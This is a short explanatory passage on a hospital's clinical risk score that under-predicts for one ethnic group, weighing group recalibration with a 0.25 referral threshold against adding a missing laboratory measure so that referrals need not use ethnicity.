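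In the first case, recalibrating the score for the group and then using a threshold of 0.25 for everyone would not change any referrals. It would look better because all patients would face the same threshold, but the calculation would still use ethnicity, and a court could treat it the same way. The hospital would face less legal risk if it found out why the score was too low. If the model lacked a laboratory measurement that explained the difference, adding it could make the score accurate for both groups, and the hospital could then decide on referrals without knowing patients' ethnicity.
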